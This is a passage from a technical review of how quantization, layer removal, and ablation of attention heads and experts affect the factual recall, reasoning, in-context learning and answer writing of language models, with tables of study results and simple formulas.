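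M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors. S measures how strongly a task's inputs act on the original weights, and N measures how strongly the same inputs act on the errors. M is the same for every task, but S and N vary. For example, if a weight's input is always near zero on one task, an error in that weight does almost no harm there but may matter on another task.

At three bits, the ratio was lower on the GSM8K school mathematics problems than on ordinary text or a commonsense test, mainly because N was higher. Rounding could therefore harm mathematics more than other abilities even if they all used the same weights. The analysis did not test stored facts, so it does not show whether facts or reasoning should fail first.

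### Facts at eight and four bits

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 9,696 factual questions, such as who runs a company. At eight bits, bitsandbytes, a standard rounding library, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. At four bits, it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 73.1% to 70.3% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 77.6% to 72.2% in Llama-3-8B. AWQ gave similar results.

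Quantization harmed recall of some facts more than others. Qwen2.5-7B named every country's capital correctly under all the methods tested, but at four bits its accuracy at naming people's mothers fell from 39% to between 32% and 34%. Merullo and colleagues found a similar contrast between rare and common facts when they removed narrowly used directions.

Some results look more like faults in particular quantized copies than changes in knowledge. A four-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.2% on the factual questions, and 1% on those asking who a person's mother is. On a second set of questions, which also asks for facts such as a singer's mother, four-bit GPTQ raised the model's accuracy from 40.5% to 45.2%. If quantization had erased most of the model's facts, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

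Some larger gains are also hard to attribute to rounding. On questions such as who sang "Superstition", Llama-3-8B scored 7.8% unquantized and 22.4% when quantized with AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may sometimes help recall. But the two copies quantized with bitsandbytes scored 4.9% and 5.8%, and the AWQ copy came from a different publisher than the original, so it may have differed in other ways besides rounding.

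*Bits and Memories* (2026) supports the idea that memory is fragile, at least for text that a model can recite word for word. It reports that every quantized copy lost a larger share of its verbatim recall than of its general capability. At four bits, a model with 410 million weights lost nearly three quarters of its recall and a little under half of its capability. The comparison mixes two scales, perplexity for capability and exact match for recall.

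Because an exact match requires every token to be right, a small drop in per-token accuracy can also look like a large loss of memory. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will recite 72% of 32-token passages perfectly, but at 96% it will recite only 27%. In the 410-million-weight model, the average length of correct recitation fell from about 28 tokens to about 12.

### Knowledge and reasoning at three bits

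The signal-noise study compared the two kinds of task more directly. Zhou and colleagues quantized ten models with up to 14 billion weights and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. At four bits, models with at least four billion weights kept most of it. At three bits, the models kept more of their commonsense scores than of their knowledge or reasoning scores in all 25 combinations of model and method in the main comparison.

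Knowledge and reasoning showed no such regularity. Reasoning fell further in 15 of the 25 combinations and knowledge in the other ten. Which ability fell further depended partly on the method. Reasoning fell further in five of six models with AWQ, while knowledge fell further in five of seven with GPTQ. The order also changed with model size, as the GPTQ results for the Qwen3 family show. The figures are percentages of the intact model's advantage over guessing.

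| Weights | All tasks, 4 bits | Commonsense, 3 bits | Knowledge, 3 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | All tasks, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7 | 70.2 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | 95.4 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 95.9 | 89.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 98.1 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 8.4 |

The larger models withstood three bits better partly because errors grew less on their way through the layers. If R is the accumulated noise relative to the signal, Q is the noise that a layer adds and G is the factor by which the layer amplifies earlier noise, then approximately

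R_next = G × R + Q

If each of 30 layers multiplies the incoming noise-to-signal ratio by G and then adds 0.01, the final ratio is 1.64 when G is 1.1, so the noise exceeds the signal. When G is 0.9, the final ratio is only 0.10. In the middle layers, small Qwen3 models amplified errors, while large ones mostly preserved or slightly reduced them.

Much the same group reached different conclusions about knowledge in two versions of an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Task-Stratified Knowledge in Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They first studied OPT models and concluded that memorised knowledge was markedly more sensitive to precision than the use of knowledge. In a 2026 revision, they studied Qwen3 and Llama-3, separated applying knowledge from reasoning with it, and found that reasoning was the most sensitive.

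The revision fits this formula to each kind of task:

−ln(accuracy) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

Here accuracy is corrected for guessing, N is the number of weights, B is the number of bits, C is the number of calibration samples and G is now the group size. The other letters are fitted constants. A more negative β means accuracy depends more on the number of bits. The table also gives the accuracy each β implies at three bits for a model that scores 60% at four bits.

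| Tasks | β, Qwen3 | Accuracy at 3 bits | β, Llama-3 | Accuracy at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | −0.96 | 53% | −1.60 | 48% |
| Applying | −0.98 | 53% | −1.46 | 49% |
| Reasoning | −1.36 | 50% | −1.65 | 47% |

Reasoning is modestly more sensitive in Qwen3, and in Llama-3 the confidence intervals for memorising and reasoning overlap widely. The two versions may have reached different conclusions partly because they used different models. The first version also fitted uncorrected accuracy, and several of its tests of using knowledge were multiple-choice, with chance floors that would have made using knowledge look more robust.

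The best evidence that knowledge fails first comes from a larger model, the 70-billion-weight Llama reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues quantized as well as pruned. GPTAQ is a newer variant of GPTQ. All scores are averages of three runs.

| Copy | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 21.6 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 18.2 | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
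| 3-bit GPTQ | 11.9 | 46.7 | 71.8 | 99.3 |
| 3-bit GPTAQ | 13.2 | 54.4 | 77.3 | 99.7 |
| Half the weights pruned | 13.5 | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 |

With three-bit GPTQ, the model lost 45% of its score on MuSiQue, which requires recalling and combining stored facts, and 29% on AIME. It lost 10% or less on FOLIO and Temporal Sequences, whose prompts contain the necessary information. Pruning reduces scores in a similar order.

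Zhang and colleagues recommend quantization over pruning for tasks that need knowledge, because quantization keeps all the weights. Their four-bit results support this, but at three bits the GPTQ copy scored slightly lower on MuSiQue than the pruned copy, though it solved twice as many AIME problems. MuSiQue may be too insensitive in this range to support the conclusion that quantization and pruning damage different abilities, because its scores were also nearly equal at 40% and 50% sparsity, where AIME scores differed greatly.

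### Long answers and hard problems

A factual answer may take only a few tokens, while a reasoning model can write more than 10,000 on one AIME problem. Rounding can cause a mistake at any token, and the model then continues from text that contains the mistake. Suppose rounding raises the chance of an uncorrected mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per step. The chance of finishing without one then falls from 99% to 98% for a ten-step answer, but from 61% to 37% for a 500-step answer.

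When Liu and colleagues quantized a Qwen reasoning model with seven billion weights to three bits using AWQ, they found large losses on hard mathematics, where answers are long.

| Test | Intact | 3 bits | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4% | 89.0% | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 4.8 | 0.69 |
| AIME, 120 problems | 45.0% | 30.0% | 15.0 | 0.65 |

They conclude that quantization hurts performance more on harder tasks. Accuracy fell by three times as many points on AIME as on MATH-500, a set of mixed difficulty, but the two drops were about the same in log-odds. GSM8K had the smallest drop on both scales.

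Liu and colleagues suspect that errors build up over long answers, because making models reason for longer generally raised the scores of quantized models less than those of intact ones. But rounding the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to four bits barely changed AIME scores in models with 14 and 32 billion weights. This rounding affects everything the model carries forward from its earlier text, so any build-up from it must have been small.

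Harder problems usually have longer answers, so these results cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. A researcher could have the intact model write the first part of each answer, then have both the intact and the quantized model finish it. If errors build up over an answer, the gap between the two models should shrink as they have less left to write.

### At which bit widths knowledge goes first

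Whether quantization harms knowledge first depends on the bit width, the model and the method. At eight bits, models lose almost nothing, so there is too little loss to show which ability declines first. At four bits, models with several billion weights usually lose a few points of factual recall, and reasoning models have similarly small losses. At three bits, knowledge fell first in the 70-billion-weight Llama, but the order varied with the model and the method among smaller models.

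At two bits, quantization may even harm reasoning before knowledge. In the scaling-law study, Zhou and colleagues found that models with at least four billion weights could still recall and apply knowledge if the weights were quantized in small groups with enough calibration text, but reasoning collapsed whatever the settings. Much larger models can keep most of their performance at even lower precision. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, kept 91% of its AIME score and 81% of its MuSiQue score at an average of 1.58 bits. The method left some weights less compressed, and the AIME loss was only two problems.

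Test format probably explains much of the apparent strength of commonsense. All five commonsense tests in the signal-noise study are multiple-choice, while the knowledge and reasoning groups each include a test that requires written answers. Correcting for guessing does not remove the advantage of seeing the right answer among the options. Difficulty may also contribute, since the study counts the easy half of one set of science questions as commonsense and the hard half as reasoning.

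The studies also categorize tests differently. The signal-noise study counts MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, as a measure of knowledge, while the revised scaling-law study counts it as a measure of applying knowledge. The same drop in MMLU accuracy would therefore make knowledge look fragile in the first study and its application look fragile in the second.

Model size limits what some tests can detect. The eight-billion-weight Llama reasoning model answered none of the MuSiQue questions exactly right even before quantization, so that score could not fall. Its AIME score fell from 42.2% to 11.1% with three-bit GPTQ, so the two tests clearly showed only a loss of reasoning.

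None of these experiments repeats Jin and colleagues' comparison between recalling facts and learning a new function from examples. Running their tasks on three-bit models would show whether fact recall still declines first when weights are rounded instead of deleted. Both tasks have short answers, so errors building up over thousands of tokens could not explain the result.

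## Which abilities fail first when layers are removed

When researchers delete whole layers from a model, mathematics and programming usually fail first, while factual recall falls less and multiple-choice scores hold up. Pruning individual weights, which like quantization leaves every layer in place, seemed to produce a different order, with factual recall failing early. Part of the difference comes from which tests researchers choose and how they score them.

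### Why a model still works with a layer missing

Each layer only adds to the running vector, so deleting one removes its additions and leaves those of earlier layers in place. Later layers still receive the kind of vector they normally work on, but it is slightly different, so their additions change too.

If a layer barely changes the vector, it looks dispensable. In 2024 Men and colleagues built a pruning method called ShortGPT on this idea. It gives each layer a score,

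Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity of the vectors before and after the layer

and removes the layers with the lowest scores. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. A layer that turns (10, 0) into (10, 1) has a similarity of 0.995, and so a Block Influence of only 0.005.

ShortGPT kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20–30% of its layers, according to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2025). *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) also argued that many deep layers could be removed with little loss. The evidence came mainly from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Results in these early papers were already weaker on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, according to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026).

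A layer with low Block Influence can still be important. If the layer supplies the second number in (10, 1), and that number determines which digit the model writes next, deleting the layer loses the answer even though the layer hardly changes the vector's direction.

### Mathematics, code and summaries

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by setting its weights to zero. The most damaging removals cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 60–80%, but accuracy on TriviaQA questions without passages by only 10–30%. Mathematics depended most on layer 23 in Qwen and on layers 15 and 18 in Llama. (These figures leave aside the first layer or two, without which the models could not write coherent text.)

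The same layers mattered in four versions of each model, which differed in their post-training. They also mattered at all five difficulty levels of one of the mathematics tests, including the easiest.

The damaged models wrote fluent solutions that contained arithmetic errors. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages a minute, Qwen without layer 23 correctly set up the division of 120 by 0.4 but got 2,400 instead of 300.

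Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models and found similarly sharp drops in programming ability. The layers that caused these drops when removed differed between models. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, for instance, made it much more likely to leave brackets unmatched. Scores on XSUM, a test of summarising news articles, stayed fairly stable unless removing the layer made the model's writing degenerate in general.

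Summaries may seem robust only because they are scored more leniently. One wrong digit makes a mathematics answer incorrect and one wrong bracket can stop a program from running, but a summary with one badly chosen word is still mostly right. Solutions to mathematics problems are also long, so a damaged model has many chances to make an error.

To test whether accuracy fell only because solutions were long, Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 200 arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing a layer near the middle of the model still lowered accuracy substantially, so the lesion had damaged arithmetic itself and not just the writing of long solutions.

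Summarisation was much less stable in models that had several layers removed and were then trained further on the intact models' answers. The table gives the pruned Llama's scores as percentages of the intact model's.

| Layers removed | GSM8K | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Two with low Block Influence | 93% | 98% |
| Eight with low Block Influence | 76% | 75% |
| Two from the end | 87% | 4% |
| Eight from the end | 63% | 3% |

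The copy without two end layers was better at mathematics than the copy without eight low-influence layers, but far worse at summaries. A single resource that helps both tasks could not produce this pattern. But the extra training may have caused much of the damage to summarisation. Copies of Llama without eight end layers kept 64% of the XSUM score after training on one collection of instructions and answers, but only 8% after training on another, so we can't attribute the pattern to the missing layers alone.

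### The gains from longer reasoning

Reasoning models usually solve more hard problems when they can write more before answering. Wang and colleagues tested whether this benefit survives the loss of a few layers. They allowed Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on three tests, including the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. To reduce the number of layers, they either removed those with low Block Influence, removed those near the end, or merged neighbouring ones.

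On AIME, with scores averaged over the three methods, Qwen3-8B largely kept its gains from longer reasoning after losing one layer, but the gains collapsed after it lost two or three. In s1.1-7B, losing a single layer badly impaired these gains.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | One layer lost | Two layers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

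Losing a second layer clearly did great harm to hard mathematics, but these averages don't show that it removed a separate ability to benefit from longer reasoning. The overall score fell more sharply than that benefit did. With two layers removed, increasing reasoning from 512 to 8,192 tokens still nearly doubled the score. The gain was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 9.6 with one layer removed, but it was larger in log-odds (0.72 against 0.40).

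Repetition caused only part of the harm. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a loop if it repeated the same long phrase at least ten times. Loops made up 10% of the intact Qwen3-8B's answers, 40% after it lost its lowest-influence layer and 100% after it lost two. But merging away two layers left the rate at 10%, and further training nearly eliminated loops in all the damaged copies without restoring their scores.

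When Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn, nearly every removal hurt its AIME performance. Nepal and colleagues had found only a few critical layers, but on easier problems with shorter solutions. The results are compatible if most layers contribute slightly to accuracy at each step, because small losses add up over thousands of tokens.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

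Most multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by removing either the attention step or the feed-forward step from eight layers of Mistral-7B.

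| Test | Form of answer | Intact | Eight attention steps removed | Eight feed-forward steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests, average | Choice of options | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| NQ-Open, factual questions | A few written words | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | A written solution | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Removing attention steps lowered the model's score by a quarter on both written tests but left its multiple-choice average unchanged. Answer length can't explain the difference, since scores fell as much for short factual answers as for long solutions. A division between knowledge and reasoning can't explain it either, because MMLU, one of the five multiple-choice tests, also requires knowledge, and its score only fell from 62.1 to 62.0.

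A model can keep its multiple-choice scores when it can hardly write. He et al. removed eight attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B and report that it did about as well as before on tests that required no writing. Given a simple word problem about selling clips, it produced a few words and then a stream of meaningless characters.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two of the methods compared the probabilities of possible answers, and with these only the first few layers seemed important. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

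Song and colleagues argue that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, while reasoning depends on deeper ones. But they scored the knowledge and retrieval tests by probabilities, and their main reasoning test, GSM8K, by written solutions. On MathQA, a mathematics test with answer options, removing any single layer lowered Llama's ordinary accuracy by no more than about six percentage points, while on GSM8K the worst removals lowered it by 60 or more. MathQA is a different test, and accuracy on it may have had less room to fall, but the contrast suggests that the form of the answer accounts for part of the apparent division between shallow and deep layers.

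The pattern also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B needed only its earliest layers to find the value paired with a given key in the prompt. On the same task, the older LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy when Song and colleagues removed certain middle layers.

### Why written answers fail first

He and colleagues attribute the gap to the last step of the model, which turns logits into probabilities. Removing a layer usually changed the vectors and logits only slightly, but changed the probabilities a great deal. They derive the approximation

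KL ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T²

Here KL measures how far the damaged model's probabilities are from the intact model's, Δz is the change in each token's logit, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The variance gives more weight to tokens that had a high probability in the intact model. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and a lesion raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the probabilities become 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1.

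This can explain why a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities begins to make different choices. It can't be the full explanation, because pruned models also fail when they always write the most likely token. Turning logits into probabilities never changes their order, so it can't change which token is most likely.

Wen and colleagues used that rule when they compared choosing an answer with writing one, question by question. They tested models from which Wanda had removed individual weights rather than whole layers. The intact model had answered every question correctly in both formats, so for each question the pruned model could still do both, only choose the answer, only write it, or do neither. This paired design ensures that the two formats test the same facts and that no failure comes from a question the intact model had already got wrong.

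On 28% of questions overall, the model could choose the right answer from four options but not produce it, with a range from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. Lucky guesses alone can't explain the overall figure. A model that had completely lost an answer would guess correctly a quarter of the time, so for every lucky guess there should be about three questions that it failed in both formats. If all 28% were lucky guesses, the model would have to fail about another 84% in both formats, for a total of more than 100%.

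Even so, the result doesn't necessarily reveal two abilities. The paired design matches the formats on whether the intact model was right, but not on how easily pruning could make it wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer a score of 10, another answer that is not among the options a score of 9, and the three wrong options scores of 6, 5 and 4. If pruning lowers only the right answer's score, to 8, the model will give the wrong answer when it writes its own but still choose the right option from the list. A single loss can produce both outcomes, so the difference between formats may be a resource artefact.

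This account fits the small drop in rank of the right answer's first token. Wen and colleagues also tested a format that listed the options in the prompt but still required the model to write its answer. Adjusted for starting scores, the loss was 21% without options, 10% with options in the prompt and 5% when the model only had to choose. This gradation would be expected if the right answer became weaker and each format required a different strength.

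In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning harmed the ability to choose an answer at least as much as the ability to write one. This pattern is harder to explain by a simple weakening of the right answer. But the reversal comes from comparing models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that the two abilities can fail independently within a single model.

Results from He and colleagues show another possible reversal, between answering multiple-choice questions and finding documents. To find documents, they used a version of Mistral trained to match questions with relevant documents by comparing vectors, which requires no writing. Removing eight attention steps lowered its average score from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight feed-forward steps lowered it only to 56.8. On multiple-choice questions, removing feed-forward steps lowered scores more than removing attention steps did. This has the form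 of a double dissociation, but the two tasks used separately trained versions of the model, so differences in training could have produced it.

### Why weight pruning gave a different order

Jin and colleagues found that deleting weights impaired fact recall before it impaired in-context learning. The layer studies mostly compare fact recall with mathematics instead, and mathematics is also fragile under weight pruning. Song and colleagues came closer to Jin and colleagues' comparison by testing Llama on science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt, scoring both versions the same way. Removing a layer generally did more harm when the prompt contained no evidence. In this comparison, answers from memory are more fragile than answers based on the prompt, whether layers or weights are removed.

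Where the orders differ, the kind of lesion may be the reason. Wanda and SparseGPT remove weights from every layer, which weakens each step of the computation, while deleting a layer removes one step completely and leaves the others intact. If a model does arithmetic in stages that each depend on the last, a single missing layer could ruin the calculation. Facts spread over many layers would be safer, since losing one of Llama's 32 layers would erase only about 3% of them if each layer held an equal share. Nepal and colleagues' largest losses on TriviaQA were well above that, so either a missing layer also disrupts the retrieval of facts stored elsewhere, or the facts are unevenly spread.

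Researchers also choose the lesions differently. Wanda and SparseGPT spare important weights, whereas Nepal and colleagues removed every layer in turn. Their figures of 60–80% describe the most harmful removals, which a method that pruned layers for their low importance would normally avoid.

The scoring may also have favoured factual recall. Nepal and colleagues accepted any TriviaQA response that contained the right answer, even if it rambled or mentioned several candidates, but required a correct final answer in mathematics. On NQ-Open, where Mistral also had to write its answers, removing eight attention steps lowered its factual recall score by as large a proportion as its mathematics score.

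## Removing attention heads and experts

Deleting a layer removes both its attention step and its feed-forward step, so researchers can't trace the resulting loss of ability to anything smaller. Attention heads and experts are smaller, and either could be a module, meaning a part that serves one ability and is largely unnecessary for others. Many experiments test only whether removing a head or expert harms one ability, not whether it leaves others intact.

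### Two kinds of attention head

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text contains "vintage cars" and "vintage" appears again later, the head attends to "cars" and raises the probability that it comes next. Researchers find these heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. A head's induction score is the share of its attention during the second copy that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

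A function vector head carries a representation of the task shown in the prompt. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", the head's output represents something like "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's function vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

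### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using context, and removing them made the models worse at it. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

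*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested the idea with few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to recognise four-letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as A B A B. With ten examples, the intact model was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Lesion | 1% of heads | 3% of heads |
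|---|---|---|
| Random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Heads with the highest induction scores | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Same induction heads, with only the induction pattern of attention blocked | 65.3% | 58.7% |

Blocking the induction pattern did nearly as much harm as removing the heads, so most of the harm came from losing induction. On ordinary language tasks, the lesions lowered few-shot accuracy to close to zero-shot accuracy. This suggests that the models kept their zero-shot ability, but it does not directly test whether an unrelated ability survived.

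### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

A lesion to induction heads might do harm because some of them are also function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for this overlap in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

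The induction and function vector scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Removing the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores, for example, will therefore also remove many function vector heads.

To avoid removing heads that belonged to both groups, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They used mean ablation and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads.

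When heads that scored highly on both measures were included, removing either induction heads or function vector heads did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads did the most. When those shared heads were excluded, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Much of the harm in earlier experiments may therefore have come from the shared heads. The difference between the two kinds of head was larger in bigger models, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

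The result was reversed on the older measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In models with more than about 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Each damaged copy did better than the other on one measure, so this is a double dissociation between two measures of in-context learning.

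However, the older measure can hide general damage because it is the difference between two errors. If a model's prediction error is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the improvement is 0.5. A lesion that raised both errors by 1 would leave the improvement at 0.5, even though the model would be much worse at predicting text.

Yin and Steinhardt did not test abilities outside in-context learning. The next step is to remove function vector heads and ask the model factual questions without examples. If it still answered them correctly, the lesion would impair in-context learning but spare fact recall, a result missing from the pruning studies.

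Accuracy alone also doesn't show what a lesion to these heads has destroyed. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes recognising which labels a prompt allows from learning which of them fits each input. Removing the heads most important for recognition cut the share of answers that used an allowed label from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing induction heads had a similar effect, so some of the lost accuracy came from answers that weren't among the allowed labels.

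The importance of induction heads also depends on how a model was trained. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same text in the same order. One was an ordinary model with about three billion weights, one started small and grew by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

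### Recalling a list in order

Induction heads should matter most when a model has to repeat something exactly. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) showed models examples of lists followed by their copies, then gave them lists of 14 letters to repeat. They measured how likely a model was, after recalling one item, to recall the next one on the list.

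In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, this chance was 0.98 before any heads were removed. It fell to 0.28 when Bajaj and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, but only to 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads. The gap was much smaller in the base version, where the chance was 0.64 after they removed the high-scoring heads and 0.80 after they removed random ones. When they removed 25 heads, the base version did slightly worse without the random heads (0.46) than without the high-scoring ones (0.54).

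Bajaj and colleagues showed that these heads matter for ordered recall, but they did not test other in-context tasks or unrelated abilities. Their result is not yet a dissociation, because the damaged model might also have lost its ability to do arithmetic or name capitals.

A list of high-scoring heads can also leave out others that contribute to the same ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports another experiment that measured only copying. Five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy random tokens. Disabling 30 heads that the researchers had identified from the model's weights alone removed 94.7% of that ability. Disabling random groups of 30 heads, spread over the layers in the same way, removed a median of 1.9%.

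### Copying words and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest double dissociation between heads. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which spans several tokens, a token head attends to the next token and a concept head attends to the last token of the word.

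Feucht and colleagues identified concept heads by measuring how much each head raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had written the first. A head that does this must carry information about more than the next token. They then mean-ablated the top heads of each kind and gave the models, including Llama-2-7B, lists of ten words to copy or transform.

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
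|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Largely intact | Intact |
| Concept induction heads | Intact | Impaired | Intact |

Each lesion spared what the other harmed, so the two lesions can't differ only in severity. The model could still copy English words after either lesion because both routes can copy them, just as both routes can read MINT in the two-route theory of reading. A model without its token heads also paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient who read CANARY as "parrot".

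Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. All the tasks involve reproducing or transforming a list in the prompt, so the experiment separates two ways of using context and does not test abilities such as arithmetic.

### Heads for mathematics and programming

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did test unrelated abilities. They removed many random groups of heads and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to a task:

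score ≈ baseline + sum of x_j over the removed heads

Here x_j is the change in score from removing head j. The method assumes that most of these changes are zero and that the rest are additive, so it ignores compensation between heads. It needs up to 50 times fewer tests than removing each head in turn.

Bair and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Setting the outputs of just five attention heads to zero lowered scores on tasks such as mathematics or programming by up to 60%, but had little effect on unrelated tasks. They also found "universal heads", whose removal harmed many abilities at once.

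This is better evidence for modules than a loss on one task, but the test format may exaggerate the contrast. The general benchmarks included HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC and MMLU, where the model chooses an answer, while in the mathematics and programming tests it must write one. As the layer studies showed, a model can keep its multiple-choice scores when it can hardly write. Comparing mathematics heads with programming heads avoids this problem because both abilities are tested with written answers.

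The five heads are also not enough to do mathematics. When Bair and colleagues kept a task's own heads and removed most of the others, the models performed poorly.

### Lesions aimed at different language impairments

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found much less separation. The researchers tried to make models speak like people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. They trained a classifier to tell these two kinds of speech from each other, from healthy speech and from the garbled text that damaged models often produce.

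They then asked each of 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a sandwich. They removed one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each removal made the answer resemble the target aphasia. Next they removed heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, then restored every head they could without dropping below that threshold. This worked for Broca's aphasia in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and task, and for Wernicke's in 17.

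Lesions aimed at the two impairments shared many heads. Within the same model and task, the median overlap was 54% of the smaller lesion, and the total number of shared heads was about three times that expected by chance. The classifier may account for some of this overlap, because if removing a head makes speech less normal in any way, the classifier's probability for each aphasia can rise.

Restoring one head rarely repaired the damage, though it often stopped the answer from counting as the target aphasia. In a typical lesion, 83% of the heads had this effect when restored individually while the model read the prompt. This is unsurprising, because the search had already restored every head it could without losing that aphasia. The classifier labelled 80% of the changed answers as garbled and only 13% as healthy speech.

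When these researchers tested the damaged models on new prompts, only one of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The damaged models got a median of four out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. On two MMLU subjects, the probability of the correct answer typically fell by more than half. The lesions therefore caused broad damage, and the apparent Broca or Wernicke pattern was specific to the answer that had guided the search.

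### How text reaches an expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router gives every expert a score for the current token, converts the scores into weights and keeps the experts with the highest weights. The output of the step is

output = sum of p_e × expert_e(x) over the chosen experts

where x is the token's vector and p_e is the weight of expert e. OLMoE, a model common in lesion studies, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and chooses eight per token in every layer. Two words in one sentence can therefore go to different experts.

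Researchers can disable an expert in three ways, and each makes a different lesion. Setting the expert's output to zero removes its contribution to the tokens sent to it. Replacing its weights with random numbers makes it add noise. If researchers stop the router from choosing it, another trained expert takes its place.

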